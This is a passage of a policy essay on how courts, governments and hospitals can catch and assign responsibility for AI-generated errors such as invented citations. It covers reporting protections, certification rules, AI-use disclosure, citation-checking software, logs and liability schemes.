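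The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others send reports to NASA, which removes their names and warns the industry of hazards. NASA has no power to punish people who report. The Federal Aviation Administration does, but it waives fines and licence suspensions if they reported within ten days and the violation was inadvertent, involved no crime or accident, and was their first in five years.

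Protecting people from punishment when they report errors can greatly increase reporting. In 2001 Denmark passed a law that made reporting compulsory for air traffic controllers, kept the reports confidential and gave those who filed them protection from punishment. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The number of reports depends on both how many errors people make and how willing they are to admit them, so the increase doesn't show that flying became safer. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a study of eight hospital units, Edmondson (1996) found that units with better leadership and teamwork had higher recorded rates of medication errors, apparently because their nurses felt safe reporting them.

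Sanctions and protection can coexist if they apply to different conduct. Many hospitals follow an approach called "just culture", which the engineer and lawyer David Marx set out in 2001. Under it, managers console a person who made an honest slip, coach someone who fell into a risky habit, and punish someone who knowingly ignored a serious risk. The analyst who pasted in six unchecked references was probably doing what colleagues do, and needs coaching and a better procedure. Feldman deserved punishment because he kept filing false citations after a judge had warned him.

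Rule 11 already offers lawyers some protection. Anyone who wants a federal judge to sanction an opponent must first send the opponent the motion and wait 21 days. If the opponent withdraws or corrects the challenged document in that time, the motion may not be filed. This protection doesn't apply when the judge raises the matter, as Failla did. It also depends on the other side noticing the error, whereas an aviation report comes from the person who made the mistake.

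Judges can reward lawyers who report their own mistakes. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, Judge Choe-Groves contrasted the patent lawyer who had done so with a lawyer in another case who had known that a decision could not be found "but kept silent". She warned that further AI mistakes in the patent case might bring sanctions. A published rule would be better than each judge's discretion, because people deciding whether to admit a mistake need to know in advance what will happen to them.

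Leniency should also depend on a full account of the error. Lawyers in North Carolina who had filed documents containing AI errors proposed to write an article for the state bar's journal, and the judge postponed deciding on sanctions while they wrote it. According to *Lawyers' bar journal article discussing their AI hallucination errors*, the judge was disappointed with the published article and found that the lawyers had not been fully forthcoming. Other lawyers could have learned from an honest account, but these lawyers had an interest in making their own part look better. NASA avoids this problem by removing names from the reports it collects.

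An institution can protect people who report errors and still give victims a remedy. The University of Michigan's health system began to investigate errors, tell patients about them and offer compensation when it was at fault. Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues (2010) found that new claims fell from about 7.0 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits, and lawsuits from 2.1 to 0.8. The study had no comparison group, and claims were also falling elsewhere in the state, but admitting errors at least did not bring the surge in lawsuits that hospitals had feared.

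### A signature that covers the sources

Florida has written the duty to check citations into its court rules. Under the Supreme Court of Florida's (2026) *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515*, case number SC2026-0673, everyone who signs a filing from 15 June represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". The rule applies to lawyers and to people who represent themselves. After hearing from the signer, judges can respond to a false representation with anything from a reprimand to dismissal of the case.

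The Florida rule's wording is stricter than that of Rule 11, under which lawyers in federal court certify that they made a reasonable inquiry. The Florida rule qualifies the signer's promise of good grounds with "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief", but not the new promise about authorities. A signer who trusted a careful colleague would still have made a false representation, although the judge could consider the circumstances when choosing a penalty.

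The rule is less clear about real cases that don't support the lawyer's argument. A lawyer could give a case's correct name, volume and page but misdescribe what the court decided, and then dispute whether the case was "accurately cited". A Texas proposal described in *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) is more explicit, since signers would represent that their citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. The difference matters because many errors don't involve invented cases. Legal Reader reports that LawDistrict classed 53% of 3,609 errors as invented cases, 26% as misrepresentations of real cases and 20% as false quotations.

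According to *Florida joins New York, adopting its own AI rule* (Black, 2026), New York's rule requires people who plan to use AI to understand its limitations and to keep fictitious authorities out of their filings. In California, Santa Clara County Superior Court's *General Court and Administration Local Rules* add a duty to take reasonable steps to correct false AI output in anything submitted to the court.

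Certification mainly helps to catch errors before publication and to hold someone responsible for them afterwards. It takes the signer time and may raise the client's fees. It fails when people sign without checking, as McClinton did in Mississippi. Will (2026) wrote in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.* that a signature "is not a procedural formality", but the partner who signed the brief in that case chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and must have known what his signature meant.

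The best evidence of how a check can become a formality comes from surgery. In 2009 researchers working with the World Health Organization reported that deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients after eight hospitals adopted a checklist that surgical teams read aloud. Ontario then made hospitals report publicly on their use of such checklists. Hospitals there reported using the checklist in nearly every operation, but Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) found that deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The first eight hospitals had volunteered and received help adopting the checklist, whereas some in Ontario may have recorded it as complete without properly going through it.

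A certificate is harder to sign blindly if the signer must attach something that only checking produces. Langham (2026) describes a law firm whose filings had contained AI errors and which now requires a PDF of the court's opinion for every quotation. Nobody can download an invented opinion from a court's website, and a supervisor can quickly see which files are missing. An agency could similarly require its analysts to attach each study they cite, with the supporting passage highlighted. This would take longer than ticking a box, so it makes most sense for the sources on which a decision depends.

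No study has yet compared error rates before and after a certification rule. Florida may make such a comparison possible, because some of its judicial circuits had their own certification orders before June and others did not.

### Disclosure of AI use

The Independent's *Province updated public procurement process days after Deloitte AI scandal exposed* reports that Newfoundland and Labrador changed its contract templates on 2 December 2025, ten days after the Deloitte story appeared. Bidders must now declare "all intended or potential uses" of AI in the work. The province may assess the risks before or after awarding a contract, and suppliers must switch off AI functions if it asks. Barry Petten, the minister for procurement, said the government could also refuse a use of AI or audit it.

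The Canadian Press obtained Deloitte's 2023 contract and reported in *Newfoundland and Labrador overhauls procurement after report errors thought to be AI* that it contained no provisions on AI. Ontario, Manitoba and British Columbia still had no such provisions in March 2026. The new US federal clause wouldn't have covered the Deloitte report. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the clause applies when the government buys AI, but generally not when a contractor uses its own AI tools to produce the work.

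Disclosing AI use helps an official decide where to look for errors and trace them, and it takes the supplier little effort. But a bidder describes its plans months before the work is due and cannot foresee every use, such as an employee asking a chatbot to complete the footnotes the night before the deadline. In Australia, Deloitte had permission to use AI to analyse code, and the false citations came from other tools. A second declaration on delivery, listing which tools staff used on which parts, would be more informative.

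The clause also covers only suppliers, so it would not prevent errors that officials introduce. The province's education plan contained false citations too, and its two authors said these were probably added within government after they submitted their draft. The education department called the AI-generated citations unacceptable and promised human verification.

People may not comply with rules that require them to disclose AI use. Canada's Federal Court requires a signed declaration with any AI-generated document prepared for a case, and its chief justice, Paul Crampton, promised in 2024 that judges would not hold a declaration against anyone. But Law360 Canada's *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar’s & litigants’ non-disclosure* reports that compliance has been almost non-existent. Lawyers may doubt the promise, with good reason. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann,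 2025) found in 13 experiments that people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI. Lawyers who disclose their AI use would therefore lose trust that those who stay silent keep.

A more basic objection is that disclosure can serve as an excuse. A consultancy that prints "prepared with the help of AI" on its report could later argue that readers knew the risk, much as developers do in their terms of use. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), participants estimated the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimate was too high. Advisers who had to disclose this conflict gave more inflated advice than those who did not, and participants did not discount it enough. The advisers may have felt that a warning entitled them to exaggerate. The experiment did not involve AI, but a consultant who has warned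 the client might likewise feel less need to check the report.

Florida took the objection further than most. The order accompanying its new rule stopped local courts from requiring people to disclose their use of AI, on the ground that a duty to cite accurately makes disclosure unnecessary. This makes sense in court, where a judge can check a citation without knowing who or what wrote it. It is less persuasive for a staffing forecast, because a reader who cannot repeat the calculation needs to know how the consultant made the forecast. Disclosure is most useful when it makes an audit possible. An audit also needs records, which is why Alberta asks suppliers to carefully document their AI use.

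### Software that checks references

Software can now do much of the checking that reviewers leave to one another. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested how well this works in law. They planted errors in half of 1,000 excerpts from American appeal briefs written before 2022, and added 300 model-written summaries of court decisions. Five language models then checked a sample of 390 for mistakes by searching legal databases and the web.

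GPT-5, since superseded, found 84.4% of the errors, compared with 58.2% without search. But only 40.8% of the passages it flagged were wrong, so it raised about three false alarms for every two errors it found. Claude Opus 4.8, a newer model running in Anthropic's coding agent, found only 62.8% of the errors, but 76.1% of the passages it flagged were wrong. In real briefs, where errors should be rarer than in the test, false alarms would make up a larger share of the flags.

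Nearly all the models found more than 80% of the invented cases and of the real case names attached to the wrong citation. GPT-5 also found 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misdescribed holdings, but weaker models caught only around half of these. GPT-5 found only 52.8% of wrong page references, mainly because free databases often lack the official page numbers. The score for holdings probably overstates performance on real briefs. Liu and colleagues made many of those errors by changing a holding so that its meaning was plainly wrong, whereas a real brief is more likely to stretch a decision slightly beyond what the court said.

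AI tools that check for invented citations can flag real ones. The test included 132 correct citations that a search of CourtListener, a free database, did not find. GPT-5 flagged 25% of them as invented, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9%. A judge who relied on such a tool could accuse an honest lawyer of fabricating a real but obscure case. A person should therefore check each flagged citation before treating it as invented.

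Better models won't remove this obstacle if the documents are behind a paywall. Liu and colleagues report that commercial legal databases can charge up to $100 for a single search, which is more than many people who represent themselves can afford. Canada has a free national database, CanLII, and one Ontario tribunal said that checking a case there takes "a simple search". Publicly funding a similar database in the United States would help both human readers and software.

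Some checks don't need a database. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* found that 95.6% of academic citations were accurate when three or more models gave the same one, compared with 16.5% without this requirement. A simple program that looked only at the text of a reference could also tell real references from fabricated ones fairly well, partly because fabricated ones list fewer authors. These methods help people choose which references to look up first, but agreement among models is not evidence that a source exists. Feldman's invented cases, for example, got past several rounds of AI checking.

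Academic publishing suggests that errors go uncorrected when nobody has to act on a check. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) found a sharp rise in invented references across four large collections of papers, and existing safeguards let many through. A checker restores only the first step of the correction cycle, and only if somebody must run it and deal with the results before publication. This takes little work for a short report, but the longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected had more than 1,000 citations.

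### Logs and incident reports that reach the developer

A court that asks how an error got into a brief may have to rely on somebody's memory. Just over five months after the partner in *Leiske* filed the false citations, Will ordered him to provide a timeline showing who had entered the prompts, how the output got into the brief, what instructions the paralegal had received, and whether the paralegal's corrections had made it into the final version. A saved log would have shown most of this in minutes. Without one, a journalist or judge has to rely on accidental traces. For example, iAfrica notes that the Washington Post found tags left by ChatGPT in some of the web addresses in the MAHA report.

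Logs are risky to keep because they can contain a client's secrets or a patient's history, and lawyers may demand them in a lawsuit. Staff who know their employer keeps every prompt may also switch to a personal account, which leaves the employer with no record. A firm can reduce this risk by keeping logs only for work it sends outside the firm and by promising not to search them for minor lapses.

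A log helps the hospital or law firm that keeps it, but only the developer or vendor can change the tool. Health care has a working channel for reporting problems beyond the hospital. American hospitals must tell both the FDA and the manufacturer when a medical device may have caused a death, and must tell the manufacturer when one may have caused a serious injury. Manufacturers must report these deaths and injuries to the FDA, along with some malfunctions that injured nobody. In Britain, patients and clinicians can report problems with medical software through the Yellow Card scheme, which also handles side effects of drugs.

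These channels were built for devices that break. A doctor can see that a monitor has gone dark, but may never learn that a wrong recommendation came from a model that does badly with that kind of patient. *A General Framework for Governing Marketed AI/ML Medical Devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined the FDA's reports on about 950 devices with AI functions and concluded that the reporting system was not adequate for judging their safety. The system does not cover software that Congress exempted from device regulation. If the vendor in the blood-thinner case had classed its tool as exempt, the hospital would have had no duty to report the patient's brain bleed to the vendor.

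American hospitals can also send reports to patient safety organisations, which a 2005 law created, modelled on aviation's reporting systems. Federal law generally keeps these reports out of lawsuits. The organisations can compare errors across many hospitals, but they don't have to tell the company that made the software. In 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI recommended that hospitals report AI errors to such bodies without naming those involved. Vendors would learn of these errors if each report included the vendor and model version and was passed on to the vendor.

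Law has no comparable channel. Charlotin's database records the tool when a court mentions it, and he has used what he learned to build a reference checker, PelAIkan. But many entries don't identify the tool, and no general rule requires a court or a lawyer to notify the company behind it. A court clerk could send each sanctions order to the toolmaker with very little effort, but the company might not act on it, since it has no obligation to the court. A law firm with hundreds of subscriptions has more influence, and could refuse to renew them unless the company replies to error reports.

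### Making more than the user pay

Reports give a company information but not necessarily a reason to act. Liability can give it one and, unlike the other arrangements, can also pay for repairing the harm.

Enterprise liability makes the organisation pay for harm that occurs in its work, so an injured patient doesn't have to decide which employee to sue. England already has something close to this. If an NHS hospital doctor negligently injures a patient, the patient claims against the hospital trust, which pays through a national scheme. The General Medical Council separately decides whether the doctor may go on practising. In the United States, patients of veterans' hospitals likewise sue the federal government instead of the doctor. Compensation can therefore be handled separately from blame, as a protected reporting system requires. However, patients in both systems still have to prove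 negligence, and neither scheme is evidence that enterprise liability reduces errors.

This approach fits AI errors well because the hospital controls the conditions in which doctors use the tool. But the hospital may have to pay for a flaw it could not see, and its contract with the vendor may prevent it from recovering the money.

Common enterprise liability extends beyond the hospital by making everyone who helped to build and run the system liable together, without proof of which company was at fault. Vladeck (2014) proposed it for driverless cars in *Machines Without Principals*, borrowing a rule that American regulators use against groups of companies that operate as one. Sullivan and Schweikart (2019) discuss it for clinical AI in *Are Current Tort Liability Doctrines Adequate for Addressing Injury Caused by AI?* In the blood-thinner case, a patient who proved that the tool's recommendation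 had injured her could collect the full amount from the hospital, the vendor or the developer.

However, shared liability may weaken each party's care, as it does when reviewers split a loss in the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose the tool's failure to check the date of a kidney test causes $900,000 of harm a year across all the hospitals that use it, and the vendor could fix it for $500,000. If the developer, the vendor and the hospitals split the damages equally, the vendor pays $300,000 a year. Leaving the flaw in place would save the vendor money in the first year, and it may expect to replace the product before the repair pays for itself.

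The right of contribution addresses this problem by letting a party who has paid the victim recover from others according to their share of the fault. The hospitals could recover the whole $900,000 from the vendor by showing that only the vendor could have added the date check. The vendor would then fix the flaw at once. The companies would still argue over fault, but only after the patient had her money, and they have the records and experts that she lacks.

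Contribution doesn't always work. The parties may have signed it away in an indemnification clause, a small vendor may be bankrupt, and without logs the companies may be no better than the patient at proving what went wrong. The law therefore needs to require each member of a common enterprise to keep records, and probably to limit how far contracts can shift the loss back to the hospital. It also seems unfair to include a developer that sold general access to its model and never knew about the medical tool. Lawmakers could address this by including only developers that market a model for clinical use.

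Strict liability removes the question of fault, but it can discourage useful tools. Suppose a sepsis tool misses fewer cases than doctors do. Under strict liability, its maker pays for every case it misses and earns nothing for the patients it saves, while a hospital without the tool pays only for negligence. The hospital might then choose to go without the tool, even though that is more dangerous for patients. New Zealand avoids this by compensating treatment injuries from a public scheme, regardless of fault, and barring most lawsuits over them. Patients get compensation more easily, but a vendor has less to lose from a bad product unless the scheme charges the vendor for the injuries its product causes.

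Insurance spreads the cost of errors and can improve behaviour if insurers charge less to firms that check references and keep logs. But cover may not be there when it is needed. Since January 2026, standard policy forms in the United States have let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability cover. Separate malpractice policies may still cover a doctor or lawyer, but most American states don't require lawyers to have one. England requires solicitors' firms to carry at least £2 million of cover. A similar rule in New York would have given Affable Avenue a better chance of recovering its loss from Feldman, if the policy covered conduct as reckless as his.

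### Courts, government and clinics

These arrangements suit some fields better than others because fields differ in who can check an error and how much time they have to do it.

| | Who can check, and how quickly | What should come first | What it would still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | Signer, opponent or clerk, usually in minutes per case | Certification of existence and support, with an automatic check on filing | Subtle misreadings; losses to clients |
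| Government | Staff before publication, in hours; outsiders only afterwards | A named official who certifies the sources, with a right to audit contractors | Sources chosen to suit a conclusion |
| Clinics | The doctor for some advice; nobody in time for some predictions | Hospital liability, logs and protected reports that reach the vendor | Harm that nobody recognises as an error |

Courts can rely most on individual duty, because a judge can tell whether a case exists and can hold the signer to account within weeks. They shouldn't rely on opponents alone to catch errors. In the case with the newly hired lawyer, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found eight faulty citations or quotations, but the other side had flagged only one. If the court's filing system ran every citation through a checker and returned doubtful ones to the signer, many errors would be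 corrected before a judge had to punish anyone. Judges could then focus sanctions on people who ignored the warning, and a lawyer who corrected a citation within a few days would not face them.

Government has the most to gain from copying the courts, since its reports usually have no signer. The legal scholar Chiara Gallese, quoted by iAfrica, criticised ENISA for having "no mandatory verification step". Such a step need not be expensive. Australia's employment department recovered the last instalment of Deloitte's fee after an outside academic found false references and a newspaper reported them. A department could instead withhold that instalment until a named official has run the references through a checker and read the most important ones. The official would also keep a list of the agencies that received the report, to know whom to tell about a correction. Disclosure of AI use is worth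 requiring here, mainly because it gives the official a reason to ask for the records.

In clinics, individual certification would often require doctors to vouch for things they cannot check. A doctor can confirm that a kidney test is recent, and should be held responsible for failing to, but cannot verify a sepsis prediction before the patient needs treatment. The hospital and the vendor should therefore bear more of the responsibility, because they can compare thousands of predictions with what later happened to the patients. Doctors and nurses who report a bad recommendation need protection, because they may be the only people who saw it. The vendor needs the report as well, and a hospital can require this in its next contract, even before a legislature settles who is liable.
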